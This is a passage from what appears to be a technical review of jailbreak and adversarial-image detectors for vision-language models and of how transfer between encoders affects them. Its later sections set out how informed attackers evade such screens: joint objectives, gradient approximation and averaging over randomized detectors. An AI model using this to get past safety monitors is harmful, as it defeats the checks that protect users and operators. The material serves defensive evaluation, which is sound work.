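Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a less consistent relationship between CKA and transfer. The rank correlation was 0.91 within families of language models but −0.34 between families. They nevertheless based a defence on CKA, training a model so that its vectors for harmful prompts no longer resembled another model's. On Mistral, the success rate of transferred attacks fell from 36% to 1.1%. The training also made the model more likely to refuse, so the drop cannot be attributed to reduced similarity alone. Attacks computed directly on the defended model's input vectors still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

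Any protection from mismatched vectors may also shrink over time. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models come to represent data more similarly as they improve, even when their designs and training data differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on what the representations are converging to. Convergence as measured by CKA would not be enough for a representation-space attack to transfer, because the axes must also match.

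### Why pixel changes can be either kind

Pixels belong to data space because every model can receive the same picture. In the proof, a pixel perturbation transfers perfectly between two networks with incompatible internal vectors, because the weights applied to those vectors rotate with them. Mismatched vectors alone therefore cannot explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, and the models must also respond differently to the perturbed picture.

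*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes this difference mainly to the projector. Text reaches the language model through a fixed vocabulary, whereas each vision-language model learns its own conversion for images. Training makes these conversions useful for ordinary pictures, so two models may both describe a dog as a dog, but it does little to make them agree on the unusual vectors that an optimised picture can produce.

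How a pixel perturbation behaves then depends on what it exploits. If it adds a faint texture that goes with cats in most training data, any encoder that has learned the texture will shift towards "cat", and the perturbation acts like a data-space attack. If it pushes one encoder's output to a vector that no ordinary picture produces, and one language model happens to comply in response, it acts like a representation-space attack. Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer, and a classifier learns nothing from them, which shows that an attack can avoid the shared features altogether. Similarly, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the study by Angell and colleagues, reports that text jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher.

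The attacker's goal probably matters for the same reason. To change a description, the attacker can imitate features of some other real object. To make one image override a model's refusals for any request, the attacker may need to exploit something specific to that model. Some earlier image attacks on vision-language models did transfer, but they used meaningful pictures, aimed for toxic text in general, or sought one particular output. The October 2025 study says it is unclear which of these differences is decisive.

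*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports that different encoders give high importance to different regions of the same image, so a perturbation may change regions that matter little to the second encoder. Related encoders differ less. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), ordinary perturbations tended to be specific to one model, yet they transferred strongly between a smaller and a larger version of the same design. In a family such as Gemma 3, whose models share a frozen encoder, a perturbation that causes a wrong description might transfer from one model to another, while a jailbreak might not, because it has to work through a different language model.

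### What a second encoder costs the attacker

So far, the attacker has computed the perturbation on one encoder and hoped it would transfer to the other. An attacker who knows about a screen can include its encoder in the calculation. The author's own simplified linear model, which is not a published result, gives a rough idea of how much harder this is.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise one score on the protected model's encoder and one on the screen's. For a small perturbation *d*, the scores change by *g*₁·*d* and *g*₂·*d*, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients. Suppose also that both gradients have length *G*, that the angle between them is *t*, and that the perturbation's length is limited to ‖*d*‖₂ ≤ *e*. Against one encoder alone, the best perturbation points along that encoder's gradient and raises its score by *eG*.

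If the attacker has to fool both encoders equally, the best direction lies halfway between the gradients, at an angle of *t*/2 to each. The effect on each encoder is then *eG*·cos(*t*/2). No other direction has a larger effect on both encoders, because the two effects sum to *d*·(*g*₁ + *g*₂), which is at most 2*eG*·cos(*t*/2), so the smaller effect is at most half of that.

If the screen must register no change, *d* must be perpendicular to *g*₂. The attacker can then use only the component of *g*₁ perpendicular to *g*₂. That component has length *G*·sin *t*, so the effect on the protected model's encoder is *eG*·sin *t*.

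The table gives both results as shares of the single-encoder effect. It also gives the effect on the screen when the attacker doesn't know about the screen and follows *g*₁ alone. This effect is cos *t*.

| Angle *t* | Attacker ignores the screen: effect on the screen | Both must be fooled: effect on each | Screen must register no change: effect on the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.940 | 0.985 | 0.342 |
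| 60° | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.707 | 1 |

Whether transfer helps or hurts the defender depends on what the screen checks. Some screens compare their own reading of a picture with the protected model's and raise an alarm when the two differ. To get past such a screen, an attacker has to give both encoders the same wrong reading. Transfer makes this easier, so the defender should choose an encoder unlike the protected model's. With closely related encoders at 20°, producing the same wrong reading in both reduces the effect by less than 2%, and even an attacker unaware of the screen moves its reading almost as far as the protected model's. At 90°, an unaware attacker leaves the screen's reading unchanged and so causes a disagreement, while an informed attacker needs a perturbation 41% larger to avoid one.

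When a screen raises an alarm because its own encoder detects something suspicious, the attacker wants to change the output of the protected model's encoder without changing the screen's score. At 20°, only about a third of the effect remains, so the attacker needs 2.9 times the perturbation. At 90°, the full effect remains, and even an attacker unaware of the screen doesn't change its score. Transfer helps this defender because a perturbation aimed at the protected model also affects the screen. The same sine rule applies, with the encoders' roles exchanged, when the attacker wants a filter to miss a harmful picture that the protected model still reads correctly.

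A defender cannot judge the angle between two models' gradients from the models' names. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining is strongly associated with transfer between fake-image detectors. It did not measure gradients, but the angle between the gradients of two screens that started from the same public weights may well be closer to 20° than to 90°.

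The perturbation an attacker needs grows slowly with the number of encoders. If *k* encoders have gradients at right angles to one another and the attacker must fool them all, the best perturbation affects them equally, and the effect on each is 1/√*k* of the single-encoder effect. With ten encoders that is 0.316, so the attacker needs about 3.2 times the perturbation. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the squares of the *k* effects can add up to at most (*eG*)². Tramèr and colleagues used the same geometry to count the directions that mislead a single model, and found that at most 1/*a*² perpendicular perturbations can each achieve a share *a* of the full effect.

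### What the linear model leaves out

Measurements suggest that the 90° row is often the realistic one for image classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different models were almost perpendicular for most images. Under the linear model, a perturbation computed for one classifier should then have almost no effect on another, but untargeted attacks still transferred. *FlyHack* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in small networks that detect motion. Between convolutional networks of the same size, the average cosine between gradients was −0.08, but perturbations of a fixed size transferred in half of the cases, though that figure is based on only 24 outcomes.

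Transfer also depends on curvature, because a gradient describes a model only near one image and can change direction as the perturbation grows. *TRS* (2021) shows that two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries run so close together that crossing one means crossing the other. It proves that low transfer is guaranteed only if the gradients are perpendicular and the models are smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly from one image to the next. A defender who picks a second encoder only because its gradients point in a different direction may therefore gain little protection.

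The table also shows shares of the effect, not success rates. An attack succeeds once it moves the input across a boundary, and many attacks can move it further than they need to. In one of the digit experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the boundary was 1.64 away on average and the attacker could move the input by 5. Losing 29% of the effect would hardly matter there, though it could stop an attack that barely works on one encoder. The model also assumes that both gradients have the same length, but encoders can differ in sensitivity.

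Finally, image attacks usually limit the change to each pixel, not the overall length of the perturbation. Suppose one encoder responds only to the left half of a picture and the other only to the right half. Their gradients are perpendicular, so according to the table the attacker gets 0.707 of the full effect on each. With a per-pixel limit, the attacker can use the full allowance in both halves and get the full effect on each encoder. If instead both encoders respond equally strongly to every pixel, but in opposite directions for half of them, the gradients are still perpendicular and the attacker gets only 0.5 of the full effect on each. When encoders attend to different regions, as in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, a perturbation made for one may therefore be unlikely to fool the other, even though a perturbation made for both may fool them easily.

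## Laboratory tests of detectors against attackers who ignore them

When an attacker makes the protected model misread an image, a separate encoder can catch the error only if it still reads the image correctly. The simplest tests use attackers who ignore the detector. These attackers are the easiest to detect, so a detector's failure against them is more informative than its success. Some researchers tried to make the model describe images wrongly and others tried to jailbreak it, and a detector built for one kind of attack may be useless against the other.

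### Redrawing the picture from its caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, check the protected model's answer by turning it back into a picture. The protected model first captions the input image *x*. A text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, then draws a new picture *x*′ from the caption. A separate encoder *f* converts both pictures into embeddings, and the detector computes their cosine similarity:

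*S* = *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*′) / ( ‖*f*(*x*)‖ ‖*f*(*x*′)‖ ).

It flags the input if *S* is below a threshold *τ*. With several encoders, it uses the average of their similarities.

Suppose a perturbation makes the protected model describe a photograph of a dog as a bus. The generator then draws a bus. If the perturbation does not transfer, the separate encoder still embeds the photograph as a dog, so the similarity between its embeddings of the photograph and the generated image is low. For a clean photograph, the generator draws a dog, probably in a different pose, but the two embeddings are still similar.

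Fares and colleagues tried a simpler method, which compares the photograph directly with the caption by using CLIP to score how well they match. It sorted clean from attacked images with an accuracy of only 0.51 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.50. They cite evidence that models like CLIP treat a caption almost as an unordered collection of words.

MirrorCheck sets the threshold *τ* where the share of attacks caught exceeds the share of clean images wrongly flagged by the largest margin. This requires a sample of attacked images, and the paper recommends recalibrating for each generator and encoder. A second version of MirrorCheck picks the generator and between one and ten encoders at random for each check, and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. This randomness is meant to hinder attackers who know about the detector. Against attackers who don't, this version mostly did as well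 as the fixed one or somewhat better.

Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The randomised version of MirrorCheck had an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.99 on four open models, UniDiffuser, BLIP, BLIP-2 and Img2Prompt. Its accuracy was 0.85 on LLaVA, 0.81 on OpenFlamingo and only 0.67 on MiniGPT-4, where some settings went as low as 0.62. Four rival methods did better on MiniGPT-4, with accuracies of 0.80 to 0.85. Three of them alter or crop the image and check whether the answer changes, which is much simpler than generating a new image, as MirrorCheck does. The most basic methods tested did not beat MirrorCheck on MiniGPT-4.

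The detector had trouble with MiniGPT-4 because its similarity scores for clean and attacked images were too close together. In one setting with a single encoder, BLIP-2's clean images averaged 0.73 and its attacked images 0.50, while MiniGPT-4's averaged 0.65 and 0.57. Compared with BLIP-2, the pictures generated from MiniGPT-4's clean answers matched the originals less closely, and those generated from its attacked answers matched more closely. Part of the reason may be that MiniGPT-4 answered questions instead of writing captions, and an answer may describe little of the picture. That can't be the whole explanation, because Img2Prompt also answered questions and reached at least 0.90.

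The encoder used for the comparison also matters. On UniDiffuser, one attack moved the image's embedding towards that of a chosen target picture. Four CLIP encoders, each used alone, detected it with accuracies of 0.87 to 0.92. A fifth, ViT-B/32, had an accuracy of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Its similarity scores between images and their redrawn versions were higher for attacked images (0.81) than for clean ones (0.75). The likely cause is that the attack was computed on this same encoder, which Fares and colleagues warn makes detection unreliable. The encoder embeds the attacked dog close to the redrawn bus, so the two images appear to match. This doesn't explain why ViT-B/32 detected the same attack with an accuracy of 0.90 when ControlNet was the generator, since a shared encoder should have caused trouble there as well. Averaging over all five encoders gave an accuracy of 0.87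 with the original generator, so including one compromised encoder did little harm.

Fares and colleagues also tried giving each image to five vision-language models, including the protected one, and flagging it if their answers diverged. The accuracy was only 0.57 to 0.70. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that two different captions of the same image can both be right. MirrorCheck largely avoids this problem by comparing embeddings.

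The check is slow, taking about 15 seconds per image on one graphics processor: 0.2 seconds for the caption, 5 for the new picture and 10 for the comparison. Cutting the generator's steps from 50 to 10 reduced the total to 1.2 seconds, with what Fares and colleagues call a small loss in detection.

### Scoring an image against 70 general prompts

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes a faster detector that does not generate anything. It protects CLIP-style models that label a picture by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a ship". An attacker alters the picture so that a different phrase matches best. The detector compares the same picture with 70 other prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The idea is that a perturbation computed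 to change the label will also disturb this wider pattern of scores.

The detector condenses the 70 scores and a few further measurements into 43 features:

- For each of the seven groups, it records the sum of the positive scores, the mean, the spread and the maximum, which makes 28 features.
- Two features describe how evenly the scores are spread over the groups and how far the top group leads the next.
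- Eight come from a network that links prompts with similar meanings. One of them is *s*ᵀ*Ls*, where *s* is the list of scores and *L* is a matrix describing the links. It adds up the squared differences between linked prompts, so it is large when closely related prompts get very different scores.
- Two measure how far the scores in the two leading groups are from those of clean images.
- Two measure how much the embedding and the scores change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred, or its contrast adjusted.
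- The last is the length of the image embedding.

A small neural network then classifies the 43 features as clean or attacked. Training this network requires attacked images but doesn't change the encoder.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a detector with three encoders, five attacks and three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet). Three of the attacks, including projected gradient descent, change pixel values within a fixed budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that produces a wrong label by a clear margin, and the flow attack warps the image by shifting pixels slightly. When the detector had trained on the attack it was tested against, its ROC-AUC was between 91.0% and 99.95% across all 45 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack. When it had trained only on projected gradient descent, its ROC-AUC on the other four attacks was 90.1% to 99.8%.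 The largest drop was almost ten points, for the flow attack. The detector generalised well, but two of those four attacks also make small pixel changes under the same budget as the training attack. On the Carlini–Wagner and flow attacks, which are a harder test of generalisation, the range was 90.1% to 98.7%.

A much simpler detector, which uses only the probability that the model assigns to its top label, had a higher ROC-AUC than the response profiles in 6 of the 45 combinations, all on Tiny-ImageNet. On one encoder under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it scored 99.5% against 91.7%. Because this confidence score is not trained on attacked images, it is fairer to compare it with the response profiles on attacks they were not trained on. It then led in 10 of 36 combinations, but its results were far less consistent, falling to 58% in one case on STL-10, where the response profiles always stayed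 above 90%. The confidence score might be enough for an operator who screens one known kind of image, but an operator who cannot predict the images has more reason to use the response profiles.

Most of the computing time goes into running the encoder on the original image and three altered copies. This takes 29 to 30 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor, compared with about 6 for the confidence score. The altered copies make detection much better. In one test on CIFAR-10, the features from the seven groups alone had an ROC-AUC of 94.7% and detected 74.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the two features that measure stability under small alterations raised these figures to 97.8% and 88.3%, and all 43 features together reached 98.7% and 92.9%.

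An older family of detectors uses only the position of the image embedding, assuming that attacked images fall outside the region that clean ones occupy. Nearest-neighbour detectors use the distance to the closest clean embeddings, and density estimates measure how crowded the surrounding region is. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the clean average, giving more weight to directions in which clean images vary little. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Two of these checks, in a detector called GeoDetect, took about 6 milliseconds. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared accuracy only under attacks that also targeted the detector. On CIFAR-10, the older methods averaged 66% to 69% and the response profiles averaged 79%. That ranking may not hold for attackers who are unaware of the detector.

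In all of these tests, the detector ran on the same encoder that the attacker had targeted. Response profiles from a separate encoder would reveal the attack only if the perturbation transferred to that encoder, whereas MirrorCheck needs an encoder to which the perturbation does not transfer. The high ROC-AUC figures therefore support adding a response profile to a CLIP encoder already in use, but they are weak evidence for a screen that runs on a different encoder.

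### Comparing the image with the request

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) present CIDER, a detector that, unlike the previous two methods, targets jailbreak images, in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They reasoned that an image optimised to produce a harmful answer takes on some of the meaning of the harmful request. They found that attacked images were almost always closer to a given request than clean images were, but similarity varied so much between requests that no single cut-off separated the two.

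CIDER therefore measures a change. It encodes the request and the image with the encoders from LLaVA-1.5, and then runs a denoiser, a network that removes noise from a picture in small steps. After every 50 steps, up to 350, it encodes the cleaned image again. It flags the input if at any point

cos( *q*, *f*(*x*) ) − cos( *q*, *f*(*x*ₙ) ) > *τ*,

where *q* is the embedding of the request and *x*ₙ is the image after *n* steps. For a clean image, denoising should barely affect the match with the request. For an attacked one, it should remove some of the harmful meaning, so the match gets worse. The service refuses flagged inputs and passes the others to the protected model in their original form.

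Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using attacked images. They paired harmful requests with clean photographs and chose the value that lets 95% of these pairs through. CIDER then detected 79.7% of 800 attacked pairs. Those pairs combine 160 requests with only a few attacked images, so this tests variety in requests more than variety in perturbations. With images from a different jailbreak method, CIDER detected 93.9%.

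CIDER protected the models more than expected from its detection rate alone. On LLaVA, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0%, so none of the inputs CIDER missed produced a harmful answer. On MiniGPT-4, it fell from 57% to 9%. Checking took about one second per input.

CIDER did much worse on ordinary use. Models protected by CIDER lost about 30% of their performance on MM-Vet, a test of general skills such as recognising objects and reading text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to outright refusals. If they are right, CIDER refused far more clean inputs than the 5% it was set to refuse. This may be because they set the threshold using harmful requests unrelated to the photographs. An ordinary question is usually about something in the picture, and denoising can blur that detail, so the match may drop even when the image is clean. Xu and colleagues also tried answering flagged inputs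 from the denoised image instead of refusing. That restored nearly all of the lost performance but gave up much of the protection.

### Reading the protected model itself

Operators who run their own model can inspect its internal computations instead of adding an encoder. Language models generate each word by weighting the tokens before it, and these weights are called attention. *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses them to detect perturbed images. The method gives the model the user's image with an unrelated question, such as "Is there a clock?" It ignores the content of the answer and records how strongly the first word attends to each image token in each layer. In InstructBLIP, which has 32 image tokens and 32 layers, that gives 1,024 numbers. A linear classifier, trained on 5,000 clean images and attacked versions of them, then uses these numbers to tell clean images from attacked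 ones.

The classifier was trained on attacks against the language model's output with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On new photographs from COCO, the image collection also used for training, it caught 96.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean images. It also caught attacks aimed only at the encoder, and it caught at least 98% of the images that other researchers had made to fool commercial chatbots. It caught fewer attacks with smaller perturbations, 83% at 4/255 and 38% at 2/255, but the paper does not report how many of these weaker attacks still misled the model.

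PIP raised more false alarms on unfamiliar photographs, wrongly flagging 10% of clean images from ImageNet. The change of photographs is the more likely cause, although Zhang and colleagues blame high false-alarm rates on a mismatch between the attacks used for training and testing. The rate on ImageNet was 10% even when the attacks matched, and a fixed classifier's output for a clean photograph does not depend on how other photographs were attacked. However, one test on COCO also had a 10% rate. Requiring alarms on three different questions reduced the rate on ImageNet to about 6%.

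*Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes NEARSIDE, a detector that needs only one direction in the model's internal space. Its training data are pairs of a clean input and a successful jailbreak. NEARSIDE represents each input by the vector *h* that the language model's last layer computes for the last input token. The attacking direction *D* is the average, over all pairs, of the attacked input's vector minus the clean input's vector. A new input's score is *h*·*D*/‖*D*‖, which measures how far its vector extends in that direction. The threshold is the average score of all training inputs, clean and attacked.

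With 500 training samples per model, NEARSIDE's accuracy over three test sets averaged 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. Accuracy varied a lot between test sets. On MiniGPT-4, it was 100% on one set and 81% on another. On one set with LLaVA, NEARSIDE caught only 43% of the attacks because the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Moving the threshold raised this to 87.6%, but choosing the new value that way requires knowing which inputs are attacks. A check takes 0.14 seconds on LLaVA, and most of that computation is needed anyway if the operator goes on to answer the request.

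Huang and colleagues also used the direction from one model on the other, after fitting a linear conversion between the two models' internal axes on clean inputs only. Average accuracy was about 70% on LLaVA and 85% on MiniGPT-4, and was considerably lower without the conversion. Knowledge of attacks on one model can therefore help protect another even when their internal vectors are not aligned, although detection lost much of its accuracy on LLaVA.

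JailGuard does not need access to the protected model's internals. It makes several altered copies of the image, eight in the tests by Huang and colleagues, and has the model answer each one. If the answers differ too much, it flags the input. The assumption is that a perturbation is fragile and works on only some of the copies, while a clean image produces similar answers for all of them. Running the model repeatedly made the whole process take 8 to 9 times as long in measurements by Xu and colleagues.

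Research groups have reported very different results for JailGuard. Fares and colleagues adapted it to detect attacks on captions and answers, and its accuracy was 79% to 89%. On Huang and colleagues' jailbreak images, its accuracy was 46% to 58%, close to guessing. Xu and colleagues found that it detected 94% of jailbreak inputs on GPT-4V but only 32% on InstructBLIP. They attribute the difference to how well each model is trained to refuse. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests is likely to refuse at least one altered copy of the input, which makes its answers diverge, whereas a poorly trained model may comply every time. If they are right, JailGuard would give the least protection to models poorly trained to refuse, which need it most.

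### What each detector assumes

The detectors differ in which effects of an attack they detect and in what the operator must provide. The times below were measured on different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Detector | What the attack has to change | Attacked images needed in advance | Access to the protected model | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | The content of the answer | To set the threshold | Answers only | 1.2 to 15 s |
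| Response profiles | The encoder's scores for general prompts | To train the classifier | Its encoder | About 30 ms |
| Embedding geometry | The distance from clean embeddings | None to compute the distance | Its encoder | About 6 ms |
| CIDER | The match between image and request | None | None | About 1 s |
| PIP | Attention to the image tokens | 5,000 | Attention values | One extra question |
| NEARSIDE | The model's last internal vector | 500 per model, with clean counterparts | Internal vectors | 0.14 s |
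| JailGuard | The stability of the answers | None to compare the answers | Answers only | 7 to 8 times a normal answer |

MirrorCheck cannot detect a jailbreak image if the model still describes it accurately. CIDER assumes that the image carries the meaning of the harmful request. It still had an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.87 on the attacks that Fares and colleagues used, which were meant to cause wrong answers rather than harmful ones. This suggests that denoising also exposes perturbations unrelated to a harmful request.

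Detectors trained on attacked images usually have the best results, but those results depend on future attacks resembling the training set. PIP and the response profiles performed well against new methods of computing a perturbation, but PIP did less well when the perturbations were smaller or the photographs came from a different collection. CIDER does not need attacked images, but its threshold still depended on which clean inputs Xu and colleagues used to set it.

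### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these tests contain as many attacked images as clean ones, a mix that no ordinary service has. In the CIFAR-10 test, the full response-profile detector caught 92.85% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, the earlier example service, with 100 manipulated images in a million, would catch about 93 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 50,000 of the 999,900 clean images. Only about one flag in 540 would be correct. Refusing every flagged image would mean rejecting one in twenty clean images, and people could hardly review 50,000 images to find 93 attacks.

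Zhang and colleagues measured a milder version of the same effect. In one test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, PIP raised 1,000 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 91% of its alarms were correct. When they used the same clean images but only 100 attacked ones, that share fell to 50%, even though PIP's detection and false-alarm rates had not changed.

Fares and colleagues also varied the share of clean images, up to 99.9%, and report that MirrorCheck's performance held up or improved. However, their measures, accuracy and ROC-AUC, cannot show how serious false alarms become when most images are clean. A detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when 99.9% of images are clean, and ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of clean images. In one of its best results with one of its encoders, MirrorCheck wrongly flagged 7.5% of clean images, which would mean about 75,000 false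 alarms per million clean images.

Half the flags in the example would be correct only if the false-positive rate were about 0.009%, or one clean image in 11,000. A test with 1,000 clean images cannot confirm a rate that low. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 false alarms per million clean images.

A service could combine two detectors, running the fast one on every image and the slow one only on the images the fast one flags. Checking a million images with response profiles would take a little over eight hours on one processor. MirrorCheck, at 15 seconds per image, would take more than 4,000 processor-hours to check them all, but only about 210 to check the 50,000 flagged ones. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, and MirrorCheck caught 92.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.5% of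 clean images, the pair would catch 86 attacks and raise about 3,750 false alarms, or 44 for each attack caught. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an unusual clean image, such as a blurred or cluttered one, may well confuse both detectors.

A flag can still be useful when the response to it is mild. A service might answer a flagged request using a slightly blurred copy of the image, or consult a second model before taking an action that is hard to reverse. If many of the inputs are attacks, perhaps because earlier checks have removed most ordinary inputs, a much higher share of flags will also be correct.

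### Small photographs and older models

CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide and show a single object, whereas people send multimodal models screenshots, scanned forms, charts and crowded street scenes. Clean CIFAR-10 images resemble one another far more than those inputs do, which makes it easier for a detector to learn what a normal image looks like. The seven prompt groups of the response profiles suit CIFAR-10 photographs, and none covers documents or text. It is unknown how the 43 features behave on clean spreadsheets, which a service would receive often.

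For this reason, CIFAR-10 results are better evidence about attacks than about false alarms. They show that several kinds of perturbation leave traces in an encoder's responses, and that these traces are partly shared, since a detector trained on one attack also detected the others. They also allow fair comparisons between features, because everything else stays the same. However, the 5% false-positive rate is specific to the CIFAR-10 photographs. PIP's false-positive rate was about 1% on COCO photographs and 10% on ImageNet, so the rate can change substantially even between two collections of ordinary photographs.

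The age of the models affects each detector differently. The tests of MirrorCheck, PIP and NEARSIDE used open models such as BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and early versions of LLaVA. MirrorCheck needs only a caption, so it would run unchanged with a current model. Its basic version generates images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and both captioning models and image generators have improved greatly since that release. Better captions and generated images should raise the similarity scores of clean images and widen their gap from the scores of attacked images, but this is only a prediction.

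PIP would need more work because it reads 32 image tokens, while Gemma 3 has 256 and Gemma 4 up to 1,120. Even among the older models, Zhang and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each. NEARSIDE's direction is easy to recompute for any model whose internal vectors are accessible, but for closed models only the companies that run them have that access. Some models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, have no encoder, so detectors that read a CLIP-style embedding would have to get it from a separate encoder that the attacker never targeted.

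## Laboratory tests of detectors against attackers who target them

Standard attacks leave traces partly because their objectives don't penalise traces. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from image classifiers. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the wrong label's score after the classifier has switched to it, so the classifier ends up unusually confident. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the decision boundary, where a little random noise can restore the right label. A detector can catch most of these images by looking for excessive confidence or for sensitivity to noise. But an attacker who knows this can aim for an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary sensitivity, so good results against standard attacks are weak evidence that the detector would catch such an image.

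### The joint objective

An evaluator who plays the informed attacker uses the joint objective described earlier, minimising *M*(*x* + *d*) + *c*·*s*(*x* + *d*) within the perturbation budget. Here *M* is low when the protected model gives the answer the attacker wants, *s* is the detector's suspicion score, and *c* is the weight given to that score. A badly chosen version of this objective can make a weak detector look strong. For example, if *s* varies by a factor of thousands during the search, no single value of *c* balances the two terms, and the search may fail even though there are images that would fool both the model and the detector.

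Many detectors also contain steps without a usable gradient. Suppose a detector rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten. Changing 121 to 122 leaves the rounded value at 120, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. With gradient approximation, the evaluator runs the real step to get the system's output, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when calculating the direction. For rounding, the stand-in can leave the value unchanged.

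If the detector behaves randomly, a change to the input that works on one run may fail on the next, so the evaluator averages the gradient over many runs. Suppose a detector picks one of three encoders at random, and brightening a certain pixel lowers the suspicion score by 3 under the first and by 2 under the second but raises it by 1 under the third. Brightening the pixel lowers the score by about 1.3 on average, so the attacker benefits without knowing which encoder the detector will pick.

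Without these techniques, a failed attack may only show that the evaluator could not search properly.

### Ten detectors in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven recent papers, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It tested each detector against up to three attackers: one who was unaware of the detector, one who had full access to it, and one who knew its type and how it was trained but had to develop the attack on a copy.

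Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, a network that takes the classifier's hidden-layer activations as input, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

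The attacker with full access defeated all ten detectors. The table gives some of the results. Its last column compares the average perturbation size, measured as ℓ2 distance, with the average the same attack needed against an unprotected classifier.

| Detector and images | Unaware attacker | Perturbation needed with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images, digits | 98.5% caught | 10% larger |
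| Network reading hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught | 34% larger |
| Blurring before classification, digits | 80% lost their effect | No larger |
| Random dropout, digits | 75% caught | 80% larger |
| Random dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | About 5 times as large |

On CIFAR-10, even the larger perturbations were too small to see. The informed attacker fooled the extra-class detector in every attempt and the dropout detector in 98% of attempts.

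Some detectors relied on a peculiarity of the data. One looked for unusual activity in statistical components that contribute little to clean digits. Those components corresponded mostly to the border of the picture, which is almost always black in MNIST. Standard attacks brightened the border slightly, but an attacker could avoid doing so. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, clean and attacked images showed no detectable difference. Another detector flagged images whose internal vectors lay in sparsely populated regions. It worked on digits, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked photographs looked more typical than the originals.

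Keeping the detector's weights secret did little to protect it. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the extra-class detector on separate halves of the training images and attacked one with perturbations computed on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than those needed to transfer between undefended classifiers.

The dropout detector held up best. It switches off random parts of the network on each run and flags an image if the outputs vary too much over 30 runs. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, which made it look fairly robust. They traced the attack's failure to a badly scaled objective, wrote a new one that averaged over many random versions of the network, and reached the 98% success rate.

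### Thirteen defences in 2020

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of researchers who tested their own defences against informed attackers rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The early tests were often inadequate. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference had only made gradients hard to use, and that other researchers got around all seven.

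Tramèr and colleagues checked whether the newer tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. Some were detectors, and others were classifiers meant to label perturbed images correctly. Almost all had been published with tests against attacks that took the defence into account. Tramèr and colleagues at least partly defeated all thirteen, and most of the defences added no robustness. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

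One of the thirteen was Roth and colleagues' detector, which had looked plausible under Tramèr's check of published claims. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. Roth and colleagues tested it with projected gradient descent averaged over the noise, and reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The averaging made the attacked images resistant to noise, but the attack's objective still pushed the classifier's confidence far above normal, which the detector also detects.

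Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective to make the classifier's scores for the attacked image match its scores for an ordinary image of another class. That alone cut detection to 17%, or to 10% for a version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none of the images, and every image still fooled the classifier. Averaging over randomness is therefore not enough if the objective doesn't fit the detector.

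The improved attacks were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Defences with many interacting parts often depended on one or two of them, and an attack on those parts was easier to optimise than one on the whole defence. A complex defence can therefore pass its developers' own tests but still fail against a patient attacker. Tramèr and colleagues add that the underlying techniques may still have some value, but that only a strong, informed attack could show it.

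Both studies concerned image classifiers, so they do not directly measure how well detectors protect vision-language models. But they show how often developers' own tests overstate a detector's strength, and most of the evidence for the newer detectors comes from such tests.

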